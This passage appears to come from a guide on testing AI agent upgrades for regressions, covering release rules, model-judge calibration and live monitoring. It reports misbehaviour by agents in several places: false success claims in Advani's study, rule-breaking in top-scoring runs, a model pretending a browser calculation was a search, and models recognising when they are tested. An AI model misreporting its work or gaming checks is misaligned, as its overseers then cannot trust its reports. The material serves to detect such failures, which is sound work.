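Researchers have found flips in language model upgrades since they first looked for them. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) studied models from the Llama, Vicuna and Phi families that had been adapted to particular tasks. On a test that asks how a short passage continues, accuracy barely changed from Llama 1 (72.7%) to Llama 2 (72.9%), but 10.3% of all cases flipped from right to wrong. The upgrade from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 raised accuracy by eight points, and only 3.1% of cases flipped. In general, flips were more common when the new model was only slightly better.

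They also trained a small add-on for the new model to try to prevent flips. The training kept the model with the add-on close to the new model when it predicted the next word correctly, and moved it towards the old model when it didn't. This cut the Llama flips by about 40% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. It helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one, and for Phi 2 on the same test it slightly increased the flips. A team that rents a model through an API usually can't retrain it like this, so it has to detect the flips instead.

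A team could save a lot of work if it could predict which cases will flip and test only those. Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that predicts flips. They studied six upgrades between open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using six tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Five of the upgrades were between fairly similar models. The sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, was a much larger jump, and they treated it separately.

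Some signals use one model, such as the new model's confidence in its answer. Others compare the old and new models, such as how much more probability the new model assigns to its own answer than the old model does. Each signal's score is how often it ranks a flipped case as riskier than one that stayed correct. Guessing would score 50%.

No signal worked everywhere. The new model's confidence scored 82–85% on MMLU-Pro, but only 42% for one upgrade on a programming test, which is worse than guessing. Comparisons between the two models were more useful for programming and harder mathematics, but the best comparison depended on the upgrade. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one. The flips were not simply the cases that were hard for the old model, especially in programming.

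The high scores on MMLU-Pro also depended on knowing which questions the old model had answered correctly, which a team doesn't know for live requests. Without that knowledge, the new model's confidence scored only 59–63%. In a trial of three upgrades, Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. The best signal for each upgrade caught 29–40% of the negative flips. But only one of the comparison signals clearly raised overall accuracy, because the old model also got wrong some cases that the new one would have got right.

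They studied small models that answered once, not agents. The signals also require access to the models' internal calculations, which providers of closed models don't offer. For now, the shop has little choice but to run its whole test set after every upgrade.

### A release rule

Before it runs the test, the shop should decide what result would stop a release. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away a bad result for a version it already wants. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* similarly fixes in advance how large a difference counts as negligible.

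Each kind of error needs its own limit. On accuracy alone, the cautious version of the refund agent would look almost as good as the old one (93% against 94% on the balanced set), despite its many needless escalations. A reasonable set of limits might be:

| Kind of error | Largest acceptable increase | Effect on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Missed escalation | 5 points | 2 more a day, costing about $190 |
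| Needless escalation | 4 points | 38 more a day, costing about $190 |
| Payment without an identity check | No failures in 300 separate cases | True rate probably below 1% |

For the two escalation errors, the shop calculates the increase and its 95% confidence interval, then applies these rules:

1. If the whole interval is below the limit for both errors, the version can go out.
2. If the whole interval is above the limit for either error, the shop blocks the release.
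3. Otherwise, the shop runs one further batch of new cases, whose size it chose in advance, and blocks the release if the result is still unclear.

The new version's miss rate rose by 20 points, with an interval from 10 to 30, so the shop blocks it. The third rule allows only one more batch because a team that keeps testing until a version passes will eventually approve a bad one.

Requiring only "no significant regression" would be a much weaker standard. The new version would usually pass a test of 20 cases, and a team could make passing more likely by testing even fewer. Under the shop's rule, a smaller test gives a wider interval, so a version is less likely to pass.

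The stricter rule also blocks good versions if the test is too small. Suppose a new version is exactly as good as the old one, and each has a 90% chance of being right on any given difficult case. With one run of each version on 100 cases, the interval extends about eight points either way, and the new version would meet the 5-point limit only about a fifth of the time. With ten runs per case, it would meet the limit about 96% of the time. If the shop can't do that many runs, it needs more cases or a looser limit.

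Forbidden actions need a separate limit because an agent can score well while taking them. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiment, 10 of the 312 runs broke the rules on how the agent could use the data, including the seven runs with the highest scores.

The 300 cases for the identity check must be separate claims, because running 30 claims ten times each gives much less evidence about how the agent handles other claims. Even then, a failure rate just under 1% could mean several unchecked payments a day if the agent pays hundreds of refunds daily. Testing for a much lower rate would take thousands of cases, so the shop would do better to have ordinary code refuse any payment without an identity check, and to test that code before each release.

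## Whether a language model can do the grading

The shop has labelled 200 cases, but its agent handles 1,000 new, unlabelled requests a day. A model judge could grade all of them within hours. It could also grade text that ordinary code can't, for example by checking whether the agent explained a refusal clearly or whether a customer's story contradicts the order record.

Jackson and Khan of the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, describe an error that only a language model grader was likely to catch. They asked an agent whether average Airbnb prices differed significantly between New York's boroughs. The agent looked up the right averages but not the number of listings behind each, then ran a statistical test with a made-up sample size of five, the number of boroughs. The code ran without an error, but the result was meaningless. In their tests, an answer now passes only if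 code confirms the numbers and at least two of three runs of a model judge approve the method.

Anthropic recommends code graders where possible and model graders where necessary, because model graders cost more and can give different verdicts on the same trace. Taking a majority vote over several runs can reduce this inconsistency. If a model grader is wrong 20% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote of three runs is wrong about 10% of the time. But if the grader misreads the policy in the same way in all three runs, the vote is no better than a single run.

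### How to build a judge

Husain thinks the most common mistake is asking one judge to find many kinds of error. He recommends a separate judge for each type of failure, with a pass-or-fail verdict, since people and models both apply a five-point scale inconsistently. One of his examples is a judge that checks only whether the assistant escalated to a human when required. Anthropic also gives each judge one aspect to grade, and lets it answer "Unknown" instead of guessing when it lacks the information.

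The refund shop could ask the judge an even narrower question, whether the customer's account contradicts the order record. The judge would answer "yes", "no" or "unknown", and code would check whether the agent opened a ticket. The shop would send cases marked "unknown" to a person. Husain advises giving a judge only the parts of the trace it needs, so this judge would see the customer's messages and the order record but not the agent's reply.

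The team then compares the judge with people. Of the 100 to 200 labelled examples that Husain suggests for each type of failure, 10–20% can go into the judge's prompt. The team uses about half of the rest to improve the prompt, and keeps the other half for a final test. Two numbers matter in that test:

- The catch rate is the share of real errors that the judge flags.
- The false alarm rate is the share of correct decisions that it flags.

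Overall agreement can hide a poor catch rate, just as overall accuracy hides missed escalations. A judge that never flags anything would agree with people on 98.8% of the new version's escalations, if only misses count as errors. Estimates of the catch rate are also fairly rough. If a judge catches 40 of 50 labelled errors, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%.

Recent studies report good agreement on narrow questions. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge decided whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (87%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (97%). In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checked whether recommended items were in a catalogue. It accepted 8 items that weren't and rejected 16 that were. A simple rule that compares words did slightly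 better than the judge on one of the catalogues. The people who labelled the items could see the judge's verdict, which probably made the agreement look better than it was.

Model grading can be much worse on open-ended questions. When Jackson and Khan used a model to grade whether chatbots had given harmful advice, its grades differed so much from their own reading that they graded the answers by hand.

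### When nobody acts on the judge's findings

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Their software generated test conversations of five to nine customer messages. A model judge scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the request, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its service. A separate automatic gate decided whether the conversation passed.

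In one batch, people reading the transcripts found nine recurring faults, and the gate caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the gate caught none. Many of these faults could be seen only by comparing several messages. For example, a customer might mention a dairy allergy after putting a latte in the cart, then tell the agent to confirm the order anyway.

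But the judge had often noted such faults. In 220 conversations it left 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of which concerned the cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. It had no category for these, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate didn't use the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule, so the paper's title describes the gate better than the judge.

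The researchers conclude that the judge usually detected the defects. That is slightly too strong, because they didn't measure how many of its notes were right, and a judge that comments on 57% of conversations may raise many false alarms. The task was also hard for people. When two annotators independently read 80 conversations, one found 15 defective and the other found 9, and they agreed on 8. Still, a team can easily avoid the main fault by giving the judge a category for the decision the team cares about and making sure someone sees any failing verdict.

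### Advani's study of false success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, by Laksh Advani of the University of Colorado, measures how often agents claim success when the database shows otherwise, and whether model judges detect these false claims.

The first dataset is 9,876 traces from τ²-bench's public leaderboard, produced by eight families of models. The benchmark's own database check marked 1,730 of them as failures. Advani sorted these by searching the agent's closing message for set phrases. A message with "successfully" or "has been processed" counted as a false success (616 traces), and one with "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human" counted as an honest failure (753). A message with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous (361). Human labels for 200 traces matched the phrase search 91.5% of the time. GPT-5, given the same definitions, matched the human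 labels 83.5% of the time.

False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in retail, but only 3% in telecom. In the telecom tasks the simulated customer can check the phone, which may expose false claims before the conversation ends. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on one domain with only 15 false successes. The share varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model's written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action must have worked, without any check that it had.

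The second dataset comes from AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps for shopping, payments and email. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so labelling their runs doesn't depend on how they word their messages. Advani kept only the two agent designs that ever recorded "fail", because the other two recorded "success" whenever they finished, which made their status uninformative. Advani also kept only failed runs in which the agent had recorded a status. Of these 1,879 runs, 75.8% were false successes.

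### How well the judges did

Advani gave five judges a balanced sample of 295 τ²-bench traces and asked them whether the agent had completed the task and how confident they were in their answer. Advani scored the judges by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. If two false successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two real successes score 0.5 and 0.2, the false success scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.

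| Method | AUROC on τ²-bench |
|---|---|
| Best judge, full trace | 0.58 |
| Best judge, closing message removed | 0.64 |
| Best judge, given the full task specification | 0.63 |
| Simple text classifiers, on tasks they hadn't seen | 0.83–0.85 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge in all three rows. The task specification included the list of actions the agent should have taken, which the agent never saw. Instructions to work through a checklist or go through the trace turn by turn didn't help much either.

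The simplest classifier counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and learns from labelled traces which suggest a false success. It did about as well as a neural network with 184 million parameters. One of the classifiers took about a millisecond per trace, while a judge took about four seconds.

In the study, a team that can review only 10% of traces finds 72% of the false successes if it uses the classifier to choose them, and 13% if it uses the best judge. These figures aren't comparable, because the reported precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the traces used to test the classifier and about 45% of those used to test the judge. When 45% of traces are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of traces can find only 22% of the false successes.

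The 72% also looks too high for new tasks. It roughly corresponds to an AUROC of 0.94, which Advani reports for a classifier trained and tested on the same tasks. A rough calculation, assuming bell-shaped scores and 7% false successes for both methods, gives the classifier about 45% on new tasks and the judge about 20%. The classifier is still better, but by a factor of about two instead of five.

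### Why the judges did badly

Language-model judges rated failed runs as more suspicious when the agent admitted failure than when it claimed success. The average gap was 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Advani thinks the judges treat confident closing language as proof that the agent finished.

A small experiment gives more direct evidence. Advani had a model rewrite the closing messages of honestly reported failures to claim success, and left the tool calls unchanged. Two of the judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each changed its verdict on 11 of 45 traces (24%). Human readers are also more likely to accept a wrong answer when it is well argued.

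Confident language can't be the whole explanation, because hiding the closing message raised the best score only from 0.58 to 0.64. One judge, DeepSeek-R1, did slightly worse without the message.

The wording of the prompt may have caused some of the judges' errors, but it probably isn't the main cause either. The prompt asked whether the agent had completed the task that the user requested. Suppose the refund agent pays a claim that it should have escalated, then truthfully reports the payment. The phrase search would label the run a false success, because the database is wrong and the message contains "has been processed". But the agent did what the customer asked, so a judge could reasonably answer "completed". The task specification should have resolved this ambiguity, but the judges still did badly with it.

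Some of the labels may also be wrong, because the study uses τ²-bench's verdicts as labels and some of the airline tasks had faults. If an agent did the right thing on a faulty task but τ²-bench failed the run, the study would have marked a judge wrong for passing it.

On AppWorld, the best judge scored 0.54 at separating false successes from honest failures. A perfect judge would rate both as failed and score about 0.5, so this result doesn't show that judges overlook false successes.

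### How far the study applies

This is a workshop paper by a single author. Its judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. In the study of corrupt successes, GPT-5 answered specific questions, and a review confirmed nearly all of the airline runs it flagged. This suggests that a more capable judge with narrower questions can be fairly reliable when it reports a violation, though the result doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed.

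The classifiers have an advantage over the judges because they can learn the wording of the closing message, which Advani used to select the false successes. Masking the 30 most useful terms made almost no difference, and a classifier that never saw the closing message did nearly as well as one that did. But the same tasks appear to have been in both training and testing, so these checks are less convincing than checks on new tasks would be.

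A classifier trained on airline traces and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised this to between 0.79 and 0.83. A classifier trained on traces from 2024 models scored 0.73 on traces from newer models. The shop would therefore have to label its own traces to train a classifier, and probably more after an upgrade. Advani recommends using the classifier to choose traces for people to read, because half of the traces it flagged at the 10% setting were false alarms.

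### Judges that can look things up

A judge that only reads the trace cannot find a fact the agent never looked up, such as the claim history in the coffee-machine case, but one with access to the database could. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving their judge the same cart lookup that the agent uses, though they haven't tested it.

*AJ-Bench* (2026) tests judges that use tools to inspect the system before they give a verdict. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a judge lists what must be confirmed about a run in a graphical application. If the recorded evidence isn't enough, a second model inspects the live application and reports back. This second model is instructed not to finish or repair the agent's work. *Veritas* (2026) studies software that writes a checking program from the task and the starting state. On τ²-bench, this program receives the messages and the database's state before and after the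 run.

This approach should work well for false successes, because the judge can look for the refund. It is less certain to work for missed escalations, because the judge has to choose which records to open and could skip the claim history, as the agent did. The shop can reduce this risk by always giving the judge the claim history. The shop should also save a copy of the records at the moment of the decision, since a later claim or staff correction could make a right decision look wrong.

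### Correcting for known errors

Even a good judge reports the wrong error rate. Suppose a filter picks out risky live requests, such as those with large sums, and the old version of the agent gets 10% of them wrong. The judge catches 80% of errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of correct decisions. It therefore flags 8% of requests correctly and another 4.5% by mistake, and reports an error rate of 12.5%. In general,

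reported rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the solution in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate).

For the old version this gives (12.5% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 10%. If the new version gets 30% of the risky requests wrong, the judge marks 27.5% of them as wrong, and the correction gives 30%.

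Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this formula to model judges and add a confidence interval. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction. The interval has to allow for the fact that people estimated the judge's error rates from a limited number of labels. If the judge grades *n* traces, and people have labelled *E* errors and *G* correct decisions to measure it, the standard error is approximately

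√[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *t*²*c*(1 − *c*)/*E* + (1 − *t*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*G*] ÷ (*c* − *f*),

where *r* is the reported rate, *t* the corrected rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate.

With 1,000 graded traces and 50 labels of each kind, the estimate of the old version's error rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the true rate could be from about 2% to 18%. Grading more traces would hardly narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the false alarm rate. Labelling 200 correct decisions instead of 50 would narrow it to between 5% and 15%. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten examples of each kind first, then working out which kind to label more of.

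The correction can also give impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one catalogue had only three labelled examples of items that didn't exist, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. Zhang and colleagues point out that the correction can't recover anything from a gate that reports no errors. A report of zero errors is reassuring only if the team knows the grader would have caught some had there been any.

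### Rare errors

Across all 1,000 daily requests, the old version misses 4 escalations and the new version misses 12. The same judge would flag about 53 traces a day for the old version, 50 of them false alarms, and about 59 for the new one. That increase of six is smaller than the typical day-to-day variation, so the judge would be nearly useless as a daily alarm, even though missed escalations have tripled.

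A model judge would be very useful for choosing which traces to read. Someone who read the new version's 59 flagged traces would find about 10 of the 12 missed escalations. She would have to read about 800 random traces to find that many. This is probably the shop's best use of a model judge, provided that the judge does catch 80% of the errors.

### When the new version changes the judge's error rates

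The correction assumes that the judge is equally good at grading both versions. Suppose the new version writes more confidently, and the judge now catches only 30% of its errors:

| | Old version | New version, same catch rate | New version, confident style |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Judge's catch rate | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Judge's false alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
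| Error rate the judge reports | 12.5% | 27.5% | 12.5% |
| Corrected with the old catch rate | 10% | 30% | 10% |

In the last column, the judge reports 12.5%, the same as for the old version, so the results show no regression even though the agent's errors have tripled. The correction doesn't reveal the regression, because it still uses a catch rate of 80%. The fall in the catch rate to 30% is invented and larger than any in Advani's rewriting experiment, but a smaller fall would still hide part of the regression.

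Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an even worse result with real models. A judge, Mistral Large, graded the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions whose right answers were known. Gemma was actually slightly better:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 |
| Judge's uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 |
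| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (could be from −64 to +53) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 |

The shared correction made the comparison much worse. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did better with Qwen's. Fiedler measures this with Youden's J, the catch rate minus the false alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by J, so when J is small, a slight mistake in the error rates assumed for the judge changes the result a lot.

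PPI++ was the only method that found the right winner, though it exaggerated the lead. It starts from the error rate that people found in a labelled sample, then adjusts it:

estimate = people's rate on the sample + *w* × (judge's rate on all traces − judge's rate on the sample).

The weight *w* depends on how informative the judge is. If the judge is close to guessing, *w* is close to zero, and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

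The judge's error rates may well differ less between two versions of one agent than between Gemma and Qwen, which come from different companies. But a comparison can still be wrong when the error rates are similar. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in how well the judge graded the two models, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points when the models were practically tied.

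### Recalibrating for each version

The shop should therefore measure its judge again for every new version of the agent. It can start by running the judge on both versions' missed escalations in the labelled set and counting how many it catches. If the judge catches 8 of the old version's 10 misses but only 9 of the new version's 30, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.01), and the old catch rate no longer applies.

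Test cases may be easier or harder to judge than live requests, so the shop also needs labels on live traces from the new version. People should write these labels without seeing the judge's verdict. They should include some traces that the judge passed, because labelling only the flagged traces wouldn't uncover the failures it misses.

Recalibration may show that the judge is no longer worth using to measure the error rate. With a catch rate of 30% and 50 labels of each kind, the corrected rate for the new version would be 30%, with a plausible range of 6% to 54%. If people labelled 100 random traces from the same risky group instead, they would get a narrower range of about 21% to 39% without a judge.

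Replacing the judge takes less labelling than replacing the agent, because the shop can run a new judge on traces that people have already labelled, while a new agent produces new traces that need new labels. The shop can make its judge depend less on the agent's style by hiding the agent's replies, as in the narrow question about the order record. It would still have to recalibrate the judge, because a new version of the agent might ask customers fewer questions and leave the judge with less evidence.

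## Whether a clean test result predicts live behaviour

A new version of the refund agent could pass all 200 of the shop's test cases, with correct labels and working graders, and still miss more escalations than the old version once customers use it. In spring 2026, Claude Code customers complained for weeks about a decline that Anthropic's checks had not prevented.

### Three regressions in Claude Code

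Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the settings and software around the model:

| Change | Released | Checks before release | How the problem surfaced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | Internal tests, with slightly worse results and much shorter waits | Users said Claude Code felt less intelligent | 7 April |
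| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March | Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, use by staff | Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices | 10 April |
| Prompt limit on the length of replies | 16 April | Several weeks of internal testing, with no regressions | Broader tests during the investigation | 20 April |

The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it acts. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the interface seemed frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default, accepting slightly weaker results for more speed. When users complained, Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. The company now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff". Its tests had detected the drop in performance, but it had misjudged how much users would mind.

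The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made its edits and tool calls. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour, which would make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, the software deleted it again on every turn for the rest of the session, and the model kept working with less and less of that record. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

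A similar bug in the refund agent could easily cause a missed escalation. Suppose the agent finds that a customer has made three earlier claims, then asks her for a photograph. She sends it two hours later, after the software has deleted the agent's reasoning about those claims. The agent sees a photograph of a broken coffee machine and pays the refund instead of escalating the claim. None of the shop's 200 test cases would reveal this bug, because the simulated customer replies within seconds.

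The third change was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it because the new Opus 4.7 model tended to write at length. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines of the prompt to measure each line's effect, and used a broader set of tests than before. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

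### What the tests and the staff missed

The prompt change is good evidence against narrow test sets. Several weeks of testing made Anthropic confident in the change, but none of the tests measured the fault, so running them for longer couldn't have revealed it. By Miller's calculation, a test needs about 1,000 questions to detect a difference of three points reliably, so even a set with the right kind of cases could miss a drop this small if it had too few of them. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt.

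The bug is equally good evidence against relying on internal use. Anthropic's staff use Claude Code heavily, but many of them were using a version meant for testing new features. The company has promised that more of them will use the exact version customers get.

People who favour hands-on use can point out that users found the problems, and Anthropic credits those who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. But the first reports, in early March, were hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback. Each fault affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a user who says that people notice a drop in quality when they work with the agent directly, but that in an automated pipeline it goes unnoticed until later tasks go wrong. The refund agent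 is more like the pipeline, because nobody at the shop watches it work.

### Why tests and live use differ

One reason a clean test result may not predict live behaviour is that requests change after a team has collected its cases. A shop that collects its cases in spring will have none from January, when people ask for refunds on presents that somebody else ordered. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) shows how quickly such changes can happen, using data from Zara, an agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment firm micro1. Software and engineering roles grew from 17% of its interviews in March 2026 to 27% in May. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants to jobs posted in April but 44% of applicants to jobs posted in August.

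The tested agent may also differ from the one customers use, as it did for Anthropic's staff. Even a small difference can matter, such as a tool that times out in live use but never in testing.

A team can also tune its agent to the test set without meaning to. Suppose the shop tries ten prompts, all of which make the right decision 90% of the time on each of the 100 difficult cases. By luck alone, the best of the ten will score about 94%. The shop will probably choose that prompt and then see it do worse with customers. Rerunning the chosen prompt on hidden cases gives a fairer estimate.

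A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 models could tell test transcripts from real ones with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. That result measures only recognition, and the earlier studies cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) differ on how much recognition changes what models do.

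### When the provider changes the model

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of changes a provider makes to a model. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks, one of which was to say whether a number is prime. On 500 primes and 500 non-primes, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the June version classified nearly 99% of the numbers as not prime. The June version also did not follow an instruction to reason step by step, and the average reply fell from 638 characters to 4.

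An earlier version of the paper tested only primes, which started a dispute. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but it had not lost an ability, since neither version could tell primes from composites.

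The two results look contradictory, because a model that always answered "prime" would score 50% on the later, balanced set, not 84%. They probably differ because the composite numbers were different. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all composite numbers in their range, and about two-thirds of those are divisible by 2 or 5, which is obvious from the last digit. The March version could apparently recognise only the easy composites.

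The distinction between ability and behaviour matters less to someone running an agent. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can break a product as badly as a lost ability. If the refund agent's model started answering "do not escalate" almost every time, the shop would lose money even if a better prompt could restore the old decisions.

OpenAI offered the March and June models as separate snapshots, so developers could keep using the older one for a while. Requesting a fixed version protects a team from planned upgrades, but not from faults in the provider's systems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults. One of them initially sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. That share reached 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers.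 About 30% of people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong servers.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there as well, so some users got many bad replies while others got none. The shop's nightly tests could also miss a fault like this if they happened to use only healthy servers.

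Small studies can't easily separate a provider's change to a model from ordinary variation between runs. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, ran 25 prompts by hand on seven Claude models, three to five times each. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they take as a sign of an unannounced change to the model. But they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so chance could explain the failure equally well.

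### How well tests have predicted live rates

Few companies publish a comparison of their test results with what happened after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this for several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models in ChatGPT. They compared OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave, with a method that replays ordinary traffic:

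1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model.
2. Cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have a model judge count each kind of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool.
4. After release, have the same judge count it in real conversations.

When a type of misbehaviour became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, replayed traffic predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Among the changes that involved forbidden content, which is all the difficult prompts test, replayed traffic was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

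The difficult prompts resemble the shop's past failures and boundary cases, which is another reason to forecast live errors from its random sample of traffic instead.

Replay was much worse at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it beat the simple forecast that nothing would change in only 11 of 20 categories, and was no better overall. Its worst error was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator but acted as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2.

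Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the live product. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Old requests also made the forecasts worse. Predictions from public conversations collected in 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations.

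These are OpenAI's results for its own method, and they cover chat, which is easier to replay than an agent's work.

### Trying the new version on live requests

In a shadow run, the old version of the agent serves the customers while the new version receives copies of their messages. The new version's refunds go to a copy of the database, so no money moves. Both versions decide on the same requests, so a sale or a faulty batch of kettles can't explain a difference between their decisions.

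If the two versions disagree on the shop's difficult live requests at the same rates as on its difficult test cases, one day's 40 difficult requests will include about ten that only the old version escalates and two that only the new one does. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.04 for that split, and a second day of data would make the result much clearer. But the versions may also disagree on up to 38 easy requests, so someone may have to read about 50 disagreements a day to find the 12 or so on difficult requests.

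A shadow run stops being realistic when the two versions say different things to the customer. If only the new version asks for a photograph, no photograph will arrive. Tools cause a similar problem. Williams and colleagues tested a partial solution on coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. They had a second model imitate the tools' responses, and gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past responses and read-only access to live services. Another model then tried to identify the real session in each pair of real and imitated sessions. It chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of this help.

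A gradual rollout gives the new version to a few real customers first. If the new version handles 5% of the shop's requests, it adds 0.4 missed escalations a day instead of 8. The shop would learn within hours if it crashed or wrote refund calls in the wrong format, but would learn very little about missed escalations, because only two difficult requests a day would reach it. A rollout is better at limiting the damage from a regression than at detecting one. In 2025 Anthropic also tried changes on small groups first, but this did not catch the faults in its servers.

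An A/B test assigns customers to the two versions at random and compares the results. It can show whether the new version leads to more repeat contacts, longer conversations or lower ratings. Customers have no reason to dislike a missed escalation, so ratings are a poor way to detect one. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 also did well in its A/B tests.

### User reports

Users can report faults that nobody thought to measure, but the number of reports also depends on how many users there are and how readily they complain. Zhang and Esposito account for this by comparing support tickets about interviews at micro1 with tickets about technical issues. A surge in users should raise both, so its effect would largely cancel out. Interview tickets fell by about 10% a month relative to technical tickets, while reviewers' scores for the agent rose.

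The shop could similarly compare complaints about refunds with complaints about deliveries. This should reveal an agent that wrongly refuses refunds or sends too many people to the support team, but it won't reveal one that fails to send people there when it should.

### Alarms on decision rates

The shop can also count escalations and raise an alarm when the number changes. This needs no labels, but the new version only lowers the count from 55 to 47 a day. That drop is close to the ordinary daily variation of about seven (the square root of the count, if requests arrive independently). An alarm set at three times that variation would sound on any day with fewer than 33 escalations, which would happen about once every ten weeks with the new version.

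Averaging over several days works better. Suppose the shop has a long record of the old version and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of days it needs is

(1.96 × √55 + 0.84 × √47)² ÷ (55 − 47)² = 6.4,

or about a week. The same approach gives these times for other comparisons:

| What the shop compares | Escalations a day, old version | New version | Time needed |
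|---|---|---|---|
| New version on 5% of requests, against a long record | 2.75 | 2.35 | About 130 days |
| A/B test with half the requests each | 27.5 | 23.5 | About 25 days |
| All requests, one version after the other, without a long record | 55 | 47 | About 13 days of each |
| All requests, against a long record | 55 | 47 | About 7 days |
| Repeated claims only, against a long record | 12.4 | 4.8 | 1 day |

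These are minimum times. If sales and faulty batches make the daily count vary twice as much, the shop needs four times as many days, such as four weeks instead of one. It should also compare whole weeks, since customers may behave differently at weekends.

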